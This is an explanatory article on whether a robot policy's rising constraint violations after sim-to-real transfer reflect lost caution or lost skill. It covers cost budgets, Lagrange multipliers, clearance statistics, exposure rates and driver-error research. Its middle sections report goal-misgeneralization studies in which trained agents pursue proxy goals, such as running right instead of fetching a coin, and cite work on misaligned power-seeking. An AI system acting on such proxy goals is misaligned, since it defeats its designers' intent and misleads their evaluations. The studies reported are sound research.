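# Lost caution or lost skill: interpreting constraint violations when robot policies move from simulation to hardware

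## Constraints, costs and the move from simulation to a physical robot

Many robots learn to move in a computer simulation before they are tried on physical hardware. They learn a policy, a function that maps the robot's observations to actions, such as a speed for each wheel. Engineers often train the policy to respect constraints as well as to finish a task, such as reaching a door without hitting anything on the way. A policy that kept to its constraints in simulation can still break them more often on the physical robot, and the number of violations alone does not show why.

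Suppose a small wheeled robot has to cross a cluttered room, and it touches an obstacle in 2 of 100 runs in simulation but 9 of 100 in the laboratory. These numbers are invented, but the set-up is close to that of *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), in which a wheeled Clearpath Jackal went from simulation to a laboratory with the same layout. One engineer concludes that the robot has lost its caution, which is roughly its willingness to give up speed or reward to stay clear of things. On this view, it used to go round the boxes and now cuts close. Another engineer thinks the robot has lost task skill. It still aims to pass each box with the same room to spare, but it drives worse and fails to do so.

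What the team should fix depends on whether the robot lost caution or skill. If it lost caution, the safety training needs to change, perhaps with a stricter limit on collisions. If its driving got worse, the team should spend the money on better sensors, a more accurate model of the robot or tighter control of its motors. A wrong choice can be hard to notice. For example, if the brakes act late and the team responds by training the robot to be more timid, it will probably touch fewer boxes, but it will be slower everywhere and the brakes will still act late.

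### Reward and cost

Most of the policies discussed here are trained with reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical score. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to finish. The reward is a number that measures progress on the task, and the cost is a separate number that measures constraint violations.

In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) used a simple task in which a KUKA industrial arm moves two joints to bring its hand to a target. Every 100 milliseconds, the policy receives the distance from hand to target along each of three axes and the two joint angles, and returns two joint speeds of at most 20 degrees per second. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, or ten seconds. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the target, so a policy does best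 by reaching the target quickly and staying there. The cost is zero unless a joint reaches its rotation limit (150 degrees either way for one joint, 80 for the other). If that happens, the episode ends and the cost is the hand's distance from the target multiplied by the number of steps left.

Every step away from the target loses reward, so without that formula a policy could avoid some losses by running into a joint limit and ending the episode early. The formula counts those avoided losses as cost. Hitting the same limit at the same moment therefore produces a higher cost if the hand was further from the target, so the cost is not a pure count of broken limits.

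The experiments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) use a simpler and more common convention. Each step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the episode's cost is the sum. One of the simulated robots is a car with two driven wheels that must reach a goal without entering hazard zones.

Ray and colleagues argue for keeping cost separate from reward, rather than subtracting a collision penalty from the reward, because nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the level of safety they want. A policy learns to be unsafe if the penalty is too low and may learn nothing if it is too high. Critics of separate costs answer that somebody still has to write the cost function, and can get it wrong just as easily as a reward function. That seems right, and the KUKA cost shows how much thought even a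 joint limit can take, but the objection applies more to careless costs than to separate ones. Ray and colleagues also suggest that a cost for striking a human would carry over from one job to the next, unlike a reward for assembling widgets.

### The cost budget

The standard way to write the problem down is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process describes acting step by step, where the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the chosen action. The constrained version adds costs and limits on them. The framework did not begin with robots: Altman's book on it dates from 1999, and its publisher, Routledge, describes a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In symbols, the problem is to

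maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is the expected total reward in an episode when the robot follows π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost. The cost budget, d, is the highest expected total cost a policy may have, and a person chooses it. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the budget. If there are several kinds of violation, each can have its own cost and budget.

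A limit on expected cost can still permit violations. If a collision costs 1 and ends the run, a budget of 0.02 allows an average of 2 collisions in every 100 runs. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, counts a policy as safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes stays below 25. Under the convention of 1 per unsafe step, a policy could take 24 unsafe steps in every episode and still count as safe. Ray and colleagues mention stricter alternatives, such as limits on the probability of a high total cost, limits on the average of the worst episodes, and separate limits for each state.

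### The multiplier as a price

The formula says which policy to want and leaves open how to find it. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ (lambda) that is never negative and acts as a price on cost. Training tries to raise the combined score

J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

and keeps adjusting λ as it goes. When the policy's cost is over budget, λ rises. When the cost is under budget, λ falls, though never below zero. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Ordinary reinforcement learning fixes the fine at the start, and if trips pay well enough the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying up. With a constraint, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate instead, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

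Go back to the wheeled robot and give it just two actions at the start of each run. The short route squeezes between the boxes; it earns a reward of 10 and ends in a collision in 5 runs out of 100. The long route goes round them, earns 7 and ends in a collision in 1 run out of 100. The budget is 0.02. Since d is the same for both routes, it is enough to compare reward minus λ times cost:

| Price λ | Short route | Long route | Better choice |
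|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | short |
| 50 | 7.5 | 6.5 | short |
| 75 | 6.25 | 6.25 | tie |
| 100 | 5 | 6 | long |

When λ is zero, the policy always takes the short route, whose cost of 0.05 is over budget, so λ rises. Once λ passes 75, the policy switches to the long route, the cost drops to 0.01, and λ falls again. When λ is exactly 75, the policy can mix the two routes. Taking the short route one time in four gives an average cost of 0.02 and an average reward of 7.75, the highest possible within the budget.

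The figure of 75 is what economists call a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource, which here is the budget. Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.03 lets the robot take the short route half the time, which lifts its average reward to 8.5. That is a gain of 0.75 for 0.01 of extra budget, or 75 per unit. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) derives the general result and states that it holds only for small changes. In this example, once the budget reaches 0.05, the short route is always allowed and the shadow price falls to zero.

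*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) correctly states that a high multiplier λ at the optimum means the policy gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. But λ is a poor gauge of how careful a robot is, because it depends on how hard the room is for that particular robot. If the steering improves until the short route ends in a collision only 2 times in 100, λ drops to zero even though the budget hasn't changed.

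Training is less tidy in practice than in the table. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) points out that the usual rule for λ keeps adding up past violations, so λ tends to overshoot, and both λ and the cost then oscillate. Adding terms that respond to the current violation and its rate of change damps the oscillations. Constraints can also greatly reduce the reward a policy earns. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that ignored costs in their tests, with a version that used a multiplier. On average across 18 simulated environments, the version with the multiplier had under 3% of PPO's excess cost above the limit and 24% of its return.

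The multiplier is used only during training. The finished policy contains neither the multiplier nor the cost limit, only a mapping from observations to actions that the multiplier helped to shape.

### From the simulator to the robot

A policy learns to avoid collisions largely by colliding, over a great many attempts. Josifovski and colleagues trained their arm in simulation with 200 updates of 64 episodes each. Those 12,800 episodes amount to up to 35 hours of motion, not counting the time needed to reset a real arm. A simulator can run the episodes in parallel, and simulated collisions don't damage any hardware. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors.

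In zero-shot transfer, the policy then runs on the physical robot with no further training. Josifovski and colleagues, whose own method does keep learning on the robot, say that engineers typically leave a policy fixed after deployment because reinforcement learning can be unstable and has to try actions that may be unsafe. A fixed policy computes the same function on the robot as in simulation, but it receives different observations and its actions have different effects.

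J_C(π) is an average over what happens when π runs in some world, so the same π can have a different average cost in a different world. *SPiDR* (2025) shows formally that a policy can meet the budget in simulation and exceed it on the real system, by an amount that depends on the policy and on how far the simulated dynamics are from the real ones. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference in how well a given policy does in each. A large reality gap need not produce a large performance gap if the policy tolerates the difference. But a policy can do much worse on the real robot if it got its high score in simulation by exploiting an error in the simulator.

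Domain randomization is a popular way to build in that tolerance. The policy trains in many simulators with different physical or visual parameters, in the hope that the real robot falls within their range. For the KUKA arm, Josifovski and colleagues added 20% noise to the observations and varied joint stiffness and damping between 10 and 1000. A policy that can cope with such wide ranges may be inefficient on the one robot it ends up controlling.

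Randomization also doesn't guarantee that the real robot stays within the budget. Suppose that the policy collides in 1 run out of 100 in nine of ten simulators, and in 11 out of 100 in the tenth. The average is 2 in 100, which meets the budget of 0.02, but a real robot that resembles the tenth simulator would exceed it. The real robot may also resemble none of them. *SPiDR* addresses this by computing an upper bound on the real cost and keeping that bound within the budget d.

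A simulator can get many things wrong, and Aljalbout and colleagues include falling battery voltage and worn parts among them. For a robot among obstacles, the main sources of mismatch are sensing, actuation and delay, and contact physics.

- Sensing: many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to the readings, while real noise varies with distance, lighting and surface. A depth camera may lose the readings along the edge of a box, for instance, so that the box looks narrower than it is.
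- Actuation and delay: most simulators let a motor deliver the requested force at once, while a real motor lags behind its commands. If the brakes of a robot moving at half a metre per second act a tenth of a second late, it travels another 5 centimetres before it starts to slow.
- Contact physics: simulators simplify friction and the way surfaces meet, while real materials deform, stick and slip. A wheel that gripped the simulated floor may slide on a dusty one, and the robot then swings wide and clips the box it was steering round.

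## What it means to lose caution and what it means to lose skill

After zero-shot transfer, the policy has exactly the same weights on the physical robot as it had in simulation. If an engineer replayed the observations from a simulated run to the policy in the laboratory, it would return the same commands, including the command to slow down beside a box. If the physical robot no longer slows down beside a box, it must be receiving observations that don't trigger the careful behaviour. For a policy that nobody has trained further, "lost caution" can mean only this. Continued training on the hardware, however, changes the weights and can erase the behaviour itself.

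A change in input alone can ruin a policy's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. When they flipped its view upside down at test time, it got stuck near the top of the map, even though its weights had not changed.

This makes perception awkward to classify, since perceiving well is part of task skill. Suppose all the simulated boxes were brown and the ones in the laboratory are white. If the policy doesn't detect white boxes, the robot drives into them, and it has lost skill. But the robot might steer smoothly around them and leave only a few centimetres, because in simulation the policy learned to leave room specifically for brown things. It seems fair to call that lost caution, since the policy still detects the boxes and steers around them, and only the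 careful part of its response is missing.

### Margin and scatter

A small model shows how the two failures can produce the same number of violations. Tape a keep-out line on the floor around a box, and measure the robot's clearance from the line each time it drives past. The clearance is negative if the robot crosses the line. Assume that clearance follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, which measures the scatter. The chance of a violation is then

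P(clearance < 0) = Φ(−μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With invented numbers, here are the simulated robot and two physical ones:

| | Mean clearance μ | Scatter σ | μ/σ | Passes that cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.30 m | 0.10 m | 3 | 0.13% |
| Robot A | 0.30 m | 0.20 m | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| Robot B | 0.15 m | 0.10 m | 1.5 | 6.7% |

Robot A aims as far from the line as the simulated robot did but deviates more from its aim, while Robot B is as precise as the simulated robot but aims closer to the line. Both cross the line about 50 times as often as the simulated robot did. The violation rate depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so halving the mean clearance has the same effect as doubling the scatter, and we cannot distinguish the two robots by counting violations, however long the trial runs.

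Clearance measurements can distinguish the two robots. About 95% of robot A's passes fall between −0.09 m and 0.69 m, while robot B's fall between −0.05 m and 0.35 m. When they cross the line, robot A goes over by 9 cm on average and robot B by 4 cm.

In principle, either repair can return either robot to a 0.13% violation rate. Robot A gets there if better control halves its scatter or if retraining doubles its margin to 0.60 m. Robot B gets there if retraining restores its old margin or if better control cuts its scatter to 0.05 m. So a drop in violations after a repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. But the repairs have different side effects. For example, a robot that keeps a margin of 0.60 m on each side can't use a gap that leaves it only 0.40 m.

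The model also treats the mean clearance as the margin the policy aimed for, which is true only if the errors cancel out over many passes. Often they won't. It is more accurate to write

clearance = m + b + e

where m is the margin aimed for, b is an error that is the same every time, and e is a random error that averages zero. The mean clearance μ is then m + b. Brakes that always act late could give b = −0.05 m, which lowers μ from 0.30 m to 0.25 m and raises the violation rate from 0.13% to 0.62%. A camera mounted slightly askew might give b = −0.15 m. That robot's clearances would look exactly like robot B's, although its policy still aims for 0.30 m. Measured clearances can therefore show whether the mean fell or the scatter grew, but an engineer needs some record of the robot's commands to find out whether a lower mean came from its aim.

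### Three senses of caution

People use "caution" to mean at least three properties of a robot, and robots A and B differ in at least one of them.

One is caution as a price: how much task reward the policy gives up to avoid a unit of cost. Since the multiplier λ is gone after training, an observer has to work the price out from behaviour. Suppose each extra metre of clearance costs the robot 1 unit of reward, because the path gets longer, and each crossing of the line costs λ. The best margin is the one that makes the total loss, μ + λΦ(−μ/σ), as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

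λ = σ / φ(μ/σ)

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. For the simulated robot, with its margin of 0.30 m and scatter of 0.10 m, λ comes to about 22.6. Put robot A's figures into the same formula and λ is about 1.5.

An observer who trusted that second figure would conclude that robot A now puts a fifteenth as much weight on avoiding crossings as it used to, though its policy is unchanged. Training chose the 0.30 m margin for the scatter in the simulator, but the observer is assuming it was chosen for the scatter robot A has now. Inferring a robot's priorities from its behaviour always requires an assumption about how well the policy is fitted to the robot's own errors, and that assumption is especially unreliable after transfer.

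Defining caution as a margin is simpler. The margin is the distance the policy aims to keep, so robot A has kept all of its caution and robot B has lost half.

In the most demanding sense, caution means keeping a margin matched to the robot's own error. If three times the scatter was the right margin in simulation, robot A should now stay 0.60 m away, and at 0.30 m it fails this test as badly as robot B. Retraining robot A with the original penalty of 22.6 would widen its margin to about 0.55 m and bring its violation rate to 0.29%. The margin would stop short of 0.60 m because, with more scatter, each further drop in the violation rate requires more distance.

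A robot can also keep a matched margin while its actual margin shrinks. A robot with a scatter of 0.05 m is just as safe at 0.15 m as the simulated robot was at 0.30 m. Human drivers seem to accept smaller margins in a similar way as their skill improves. *Violations and errors during simulation-based driver training* (De Winter, Wieringa and colleagues, 2007) cites earlier findings that drivers who steer better take bends faster, and that training in skid control improved drivers' car handling but also led to more speeding.

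It may be unfair to expect a matched margin from a fixed policy. The policy could widen its margin on the physical robot only if its observations included evidence of the scatter, such as how far its last few turns missed, and if training had taught it to respond to that evidence. The KUKA arm's policy received only the current distances to the target and the current joint angles, and a single reading of those doesn't show whether a joint is stiff or loose. Estimating your own error is also a form of prediction, which is part of task skill. Robot A's failure to widen its margin is therefore a failure of caution in this sense, but it may well be caused by a lack of skill.

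Which meaning of caution applies depends on the safety claim being made. If a company promises people who share a room with the robot that it will cross the line on at most 1 pass in 500, the robot needs a matched margin. Robot A still aims for its 0.30 m but crosses on 1 pass in 15, so it doesn't meet that standard. To claim that a robot has become reckless, someone has to show that its margin or the penalty it places on crossing has changed. Otherwise, a robot that crosses more often only because of a worn tyre would count as reckless. Proving that robot A still aims for 0.30 m therefore answers the charge of recklessness but doesn't show that the robot is safe.

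### Wrong goals and failed capabilities

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction for trained agents in general. An agent that scores well in training may score badly in a changed environment. The paper calls this a capability generalization failure if the agent no longer does anything sensible, and goal misgeneralization if it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the reward its designers trained it on.

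Their best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else scores. In the main experiment's training levels, the coin always lay at the far right, against a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places and ran the agent with no further training. The agent usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as well as before. It had learned to go right, which in training had earned the same points as going for the coin.

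To check this reading against the alternative that the agent was heading for the wall, they made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network that estimated future reward during training had learned something different. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Two parts of one system can therefore learn different proxies for the goal from the same training.

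Langosco and colleagues also count the two failures separately, recording a capability failure when the agent dies or gets stuck and a goal failure when it misses the coin and reaches the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal failures. Even an agent trained without any such levels collected somewhat more coins than it would have if the coins had been invisible, so it hadn't lost the intended goal completely.

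A policy can learn the wrong constraint, just as the agent in the coin example learned the wrong goal. If every simulated hazard is brown, a policy that avoids hazards and one that avoids brown things earn the same scores, so training may produce either. In another experiment, the same researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

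Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the system is capable of the intended goal in the test setting. Otherwise they call it a capability failure. They provisionally count a system as capable of a task if it can learn to do the task well in that setting with little tuning compared with learning it from scratch. The system's behaviour must also fit some other goal, but the system doesn't have to represent that goal or desire to pursue it.

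If the intended goal is "get past the box without crossing the line", robot B's violations count as lost caution only if it could stay behind the line in the laboratory and its behaviour fits another aim, such as getting past quickly. Robot B easily meets the first requirement, since it drives as precisely as it did in simulation and a little retraining should restore its margin.

Robot A is harder to classify. If it has room to keep 0.60 m away, a little retraining might bring it back to 0.13% as well, which would make it capable by Shah and colleagues' test. If the passage is too narrow for that, no quick tuning of its aim will help, and its failure is one of capability. Because capability is defined relative to a setting, moving the furniture can change the robot's category even though its worn motors stay the same. The team therefore has a reason to measure the gaps in the room before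 deciding what went wrong.

Whether robot A meets the other requirement, having a different aim, is also debatable. In simulation, "stay 0.30 m away" worked as a substitute for "stay behind the line", much as going right worked as a substitute for getting the coin. On the physical robot, the two no longer coincide. But robot A doesn't reliably keep 0.30 m away either, whereas Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the system does nearly as well as possible at its substitute goal. Lost skill still seems the better description of robot A.

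Too much caution can result from the same mechanism as too little. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid where monsters chased it and shields protected it. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which had seen the grid without monsters, didn't have this problem. A robot with the same fault would move too slowly across an empty floor but commit few violations, so a low violation count doesn't prove that caution transferred as intended.

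They also describe an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. At first it chopped so badly that restraint would not have helped, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the trees from most of its worlds, and it learned to hold back only after a long period of almost no reward. Similarly, if a simulated robot is too slow or weak to do damage, it has little reason to learn restraint in training, and this may first become apparent when the real machine has a stronger motor.

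Lost skill and lost caution are worth separating because an improvement that reduces one can worsen the other. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes an agent that plans using two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores them. Better predictions should make the agent more competent. But if the scores are systematically wrong, better predictions can also make its behavior worse, because it pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

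In the margin-and-scatter model, too, greater precision makes violations more frequent only when the policy aims over the line. Suppose a policy aims 5 cm over the line because it has learned to stay close to white boxes. With a scatter of 0.10 m, it crosses on 69% of passes. Halving the scatter raises this to 84%, because fewer passes stay clear by luck. Greater precision still helps robot B, or any robot that has only reduced its margin, because its average pass is on the safe side of the line.

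### When the two failures run together

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, objects that the two kinds of failure are often hard to tell apart outside such demonstrations. Researchers can't establish from a system's behaviour alone which goal it has learned, or whether it has learned one. A wrong goal can look like incompetence. Hadshar's example is a system that learned from its training images that skin tumours photographed next to a ruler are malignant, and that is bad at spotting malignancy on more varied images. Its mistakes are the same whether one describes it as pursuing the wrong goal well or the right goal badly.

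Langosco and colleagues tried to quantify the distinction by comparing how probable a recorded path would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a device following fixed rules without a goal. The method worked in a small grid world. It gave a policy that went competently to the wrong square a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave 0.07 to one that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting square moved. The researchers concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance which goals to consider and how likely each one is. A robot moving through a real room has far more possible paths and aims than a policy in a small grid.

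Hadshar also replies to the objection about hidden goals, arguing that a capable system that behaves as though it had the wrong goal is misaligned for practical purposes, whatever is represented inside. That seems right for deciding whether to keep a robot away from people, but it is less helpful for deciding what to repair.

More seriously, a single defect can cause both failures. Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that plan by imagining intermediate states and heading for them. Some of these states are unreachable. In one test world, an agent must collect a sword and a shield, in either order, before it meets a monster. The agent can't put the sword down once it has picked it up, but its planner may still propose a state in which it holds only the shield. If the agent misjudges this state as reachable, it can commit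 to a hopeless plan. Zhao added a component that learns how far away each proposed state is, so the agent can reject unreachable ones.

Zhao argues that better judgement of what is feasible reduces both goal failures and capability failures, because knowing what it can reach is one of an agent's capabilities and also makes the agent less likely to choose a bad target. Zhao bases this argument on how such planners work. The experiments measured errors in the distance estimates, how often agents chose impossible targets and how well they did on unfamiliar tasks, but did not count the two kinds of failure separately.

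The same argument applies to a robot whose brakes have worn. Suppose it now needs 20 cm more to stop, but its policy still responds to gaps as it did in simulation. The robot will enter gaps it should have stayed out of, which looks reckless, and then fail to stop in them, which looks clumsy. Both errors occur because the policy is fitted to the old stopping distance. A team that classified each violation as either lost caution or lost skill might put half of these in each category and look for two separate faults.

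### Errors and violations in human driving

Psychologists have worked on the same problem in human drivers for decades. They use "violation" more narrowly than roboticists do, to mean a deliberate departure from safe practice. *Understanding frustration triggers and emotional responses in driving situations* defines an error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their intended consequences". Ignoring the motorway speed limit is a violation, while turning left and nearly hitting an unnoticed cyclist is an error.

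Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990), in *Errors and violations on the roads*, asked 520 drivers how often they committed various errors and violations. They found three groups of answers that tended to rise and fall together: violations, dangerous errors, and mostly harmless lapses. Violations declined with age, though errors did not, and men reported more violations than women at every age. Reason and colleagues concluded that violations need to be explained by motives and social pressures, while errors come from how people process information, and that the two may need different remedies. Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995), in *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, reported results consistent with the same three types from a survey of over 1,600 drivers. *Aberrant driving behaviour* (1995), a replication with 135 drivers in Western Australia, also separated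 errors from violations, though its three groups were general errors, dangerous errors and dangerous violations.

These studies rely on drivers' reports about themselves, a method that can't be used on a robot. De Winter and colleagues' simulator study is more relevant because software recorded the driving. They looked for two factors underlying 52 possible reasons for failing a task, using data from 520 learners who had completed the same 15 lessons. Speeding on the motorway and following too closely were associated with one factor, and straying from the middle of the lane was associated with the other. Learners who drove faster committed more violations but made fewer errors. This is decent evidence that both kinds of failure show up in behaviour, but the two factors together accounted for only 11.9% of the variation in the failures.

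De Winter and colleagues give three reasons why it is hard to sort violations from errors. A computer can't observe intentions, there is no agreed standard of normal driving, and one act can involve both a violation and an error. Traffic law doesn't resolve this, because it treats driving through a red light as a violation even if the driver never saw the light. Robots are easier to study in some respects. The cost function provides a standard, though a debatable one, and an engineer can replay the same moment to a policy thousands of times with one detail changed. But one act can still involve both a violation and an error, as the worn brakes show.

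A later review, *A quarter of a century of the DBQ* (de Winter, Dodou and Stanton, 2015), compares the split to other pairs, such as what a driver can do and is willing to do. It also mentions detection theory, which separates a person's ability to detect a signal from their willingness to report one. A nervous lookout and a sharp-eyed lookout may both raise many alarms, but more of the nervous one's will be false. For the robot, scatter is similarly a limit on what it can do, and margin is a choice about how much risk to accept.

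The review pooled dozens of samples and found that the accidents drivers reported correlated only weakly with violations (0.13) and errors (0.09). Some critics attribute even these correlations to the way people fill in questionnaires. Accidents are also rare, which limits how well anything can predict them. In the review's simulation, where drivers averaged 0.16 accidents, even a perfect measure of accident risk would have had a correlation of only 0.37 with accidents. Violations and errors differed most clearly in their correlations with recorded vehicle speed, which were 0.24 for violations and −0.08 for errors. Recorded driving thus separated the two better than accidents did, which is encouraging for anyone who can log a robot's commands.

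*Network models of driver behavior* (Mattsson, 2019) warns against inferring separate psychological mechanisms from any of these groupings. Reason and colleagues had proposed these mechanisms as a hypothesis, but later researchers often cited them as proven. Grouping answers that go together doesn't show what causes them. A violation can also cause an error, for instance when speeding makes a driver miss something on the road.

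That last possibility complicates the comparison of robots A and B, which treats margin and scatter as independent. Suppose that scatter is proportional to speed, and that in simulation the robot slowed to half speed beside brown boxes but does not slow down beside white ones. It still aims to pass 0.30 m from the line, but at twice the speed its scatter grows from 0.10 m to 0.20 m. Its clearances are now identical to those of robot A, the example of lost skill, even though its motors and sensors work as well as before and the only change is that it no longer decides to slow down.

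## What separate cost and reward figures show

Average reward and cost only sometimes show whether a robot has lost caution or skill. Teams usually start by comparing these figures, which they already have, with the same averages from simulation. If cost has risen but reward hasn't changed, the robot can apparently still do its job, so they conclude that it has lost caution. If reward has also fallen, they conclude that it has lost skill. These conclusions can be wrong because cost and reward are less independent than they look. Both depend on how long a run lasts and how it ends, and people often build safety into their measures of success.

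### Why report two numbers at all

With a penalty of 75 per collision, the wheeled robot's short and long routes earn the same combined score. If the robot took the long route in simulation and the short one in the laboratory, a team that recorded only that score would see no change, although collisions had risen from 1 run in 100 to 5 in 100. Separate records would show cost rising by 0.04 and reward by 3. Benchmarks of safe reinforcement learning now commonly report both figures.

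The team can also plot reward against cost. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this for recorded runs of simulated robots. In one group of tasks, a robot earns reward for running fast between two boundaries and incurs cost if it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The highest rewards at each level of cost form a frontier, which mostly rises as cost rises. A robot that loses only its caution should move along the frontier and gain some reward for the extra cost, while a clumsier robot should drop below it. But a frontier applies to only one robot in one environment, so the team would need a great many runs on hardware to draw the physical robot's frontier.

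An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread over the runs. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the example of a policy with zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode has the same mean, and the usual rule for adjusting the multiplier λ treats the two policies alike. If the cost was spread evenly in simulation but comes from a tenth of the runs on the robot, the team should look for something peculiar to those runs, such as a white box or a slippery patch of floor, before blaming a general loss of caution.

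### Exposure

Exposure is the amount of opportunity a robot has to violate a constraint. For example, a robot that never gets near a box can't hit it. Exposure often changes between the simulator and the laboratory.

Suppose the simulated robot makes 100 runs of 20 metres at 0.5 metres per second, with 5 boxes along each run, and has 10 violations. The physical robot also makes 100 runs, but the laboratory is smaller, so each run is only 10 metres long. The laboratory is also more cluttered, with 4 boxes along each of these shorter runs. The physical robot drives at 0.2 metres per second and has 8 violations.

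| Violations | Simulation | Robot | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| per run | 0.10 | 0.08 | down 20% |
| per metre | 0.005 | 0.008 | up 60% |
| per second | 0.0025 | 0.0016 | down 36% |
| per box passed | 0.02 | 0.02 | none |

The robot can therefore appear safer, more dangerous or unchanged, depending on the rate. Which rate to use depends on the question. A customer who pays for deliveries will care about violations per run, while people who share a corridor with the robot all day will care about violations per hour. The rate per box is usually the best of the four for finding out whether the robot handles boxes worse than it used to, since each box is one chance to get it right.

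But the rate per box doesn't capture whether a robot stays away from boxes altogether, which is one way of being careful. If it took a route past one box in simulation and now takes a route past five, its rate per box may be unchanged even though it has become less cautious. Speed also affects exposure to hazards. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, note that cars on an early driving leaderboard went so slowly that pedestrians became irrelevant. Exposure therefore depends partly on the room and partly on the policy's choices, and dividing by it removes both effects. It is safer to report the number of hazards met alongside the rate per hazard.

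The same problem turns up in real tests. An early benchmark on CARLA (2018), an open-source driving simulator, measured kilometres driven per infraction. A car trained with reinforcement learning went 0.24 km between collisions with other cars in its training town and 0.12 km in a new town. Measuring by distance helps compare routes of different lengths, but a town with twice as many cars per kilometre could halve the figure even if the car drove no worse.

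Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, tested several versions of TransFuser++, a model that drives from camera and laser readings, on the same 20 long routes. The original version drove about 98 km with 1.647 collisions per kilometre, or about 161 in total. A version trained from scratch with an added collision-warning signal drove 111.5 km with 1.583 collisions per kilometre, or about 177 in total. The retrained version had more collisions despite its lower rate because it drove further before its runs ended.

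Small counts also make the rates hard to compare. In the invented example, the physical robot had 8 of the 18 violations while covering a third of the total distance. If the true rate per metre were the same in simulation and on hardware, and violations were independent, the physical robot would have 8 or more of the 18 about 22% of the time. The 60% rise in the rate per metre is therefore weak evidence that anything changed.

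The exposure problem affects the cost budget because the usual constraint adds up cost over the whole episode. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) describes this kind of limit as suitable for quantities such as total energy consumption. When applied to violations, it favours short runs. A robot that commits a violation in a tenth of its steps has a cost of 30 after 300 steps and 20 after 200. With a budget of 25, it exceeds the limit only in the longer run, so a robot that breaks down early can appear to respect the limit.

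### Runs that end early

Some set-ups end an episode at the first violation, as the KUKA arm's did when a joint reached its limit. The robot then loses any reward it would have earned in the rest of the episode, so if collisions rise and reward falls, the team can't treat the lower reward as separate evidence of lost skill.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point per metre on a 10-metre run, and a collision ends the run, on average at the halfway mark. In simulation it collides in 2 runs out of 100, for an average reward of 9.9. On hardware it steers and drives just as well but aims closer to the boxes, so it collides in 20 runs out of 100 and its average reward drops to 9.0. Both cost and reward have got worse, which looks like lost skill, although only the distance it tries to keep from the boxes has changed.

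Comparing only the runs without a collision, which all score 10 in this example, can overstate the robot's performance. If most collisions happen in the most cluttered rooms, the remaining runs come mostly from easy rooms, which raises the average. A better comparison uses the same rooms in simulation and on hardware and measures progress per second up to the moment of the collision. This measure can also mislead, since a robot may be making excellent progress just before it crashes.

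If every step loses reward, as with the KUKA arm, a violation that ends the episode can instead raise the total reward. Readers of a published reward figure therefore need to know how episodes end and whether a typical step adds or subtracts reward.

Emergency stops cause a similar problem on hardware. If a supervisor stops the robot whenever it gets too close to a box, the log will show fewer collisions and less reward than the simulator predicted. The robot will seem to have become more cautious, when the caution came from the supervisor. Unless the team counts each stop as a violation, or at least reports stops separately, the cost figure reflects the behavior of both the robot and the supervisor.

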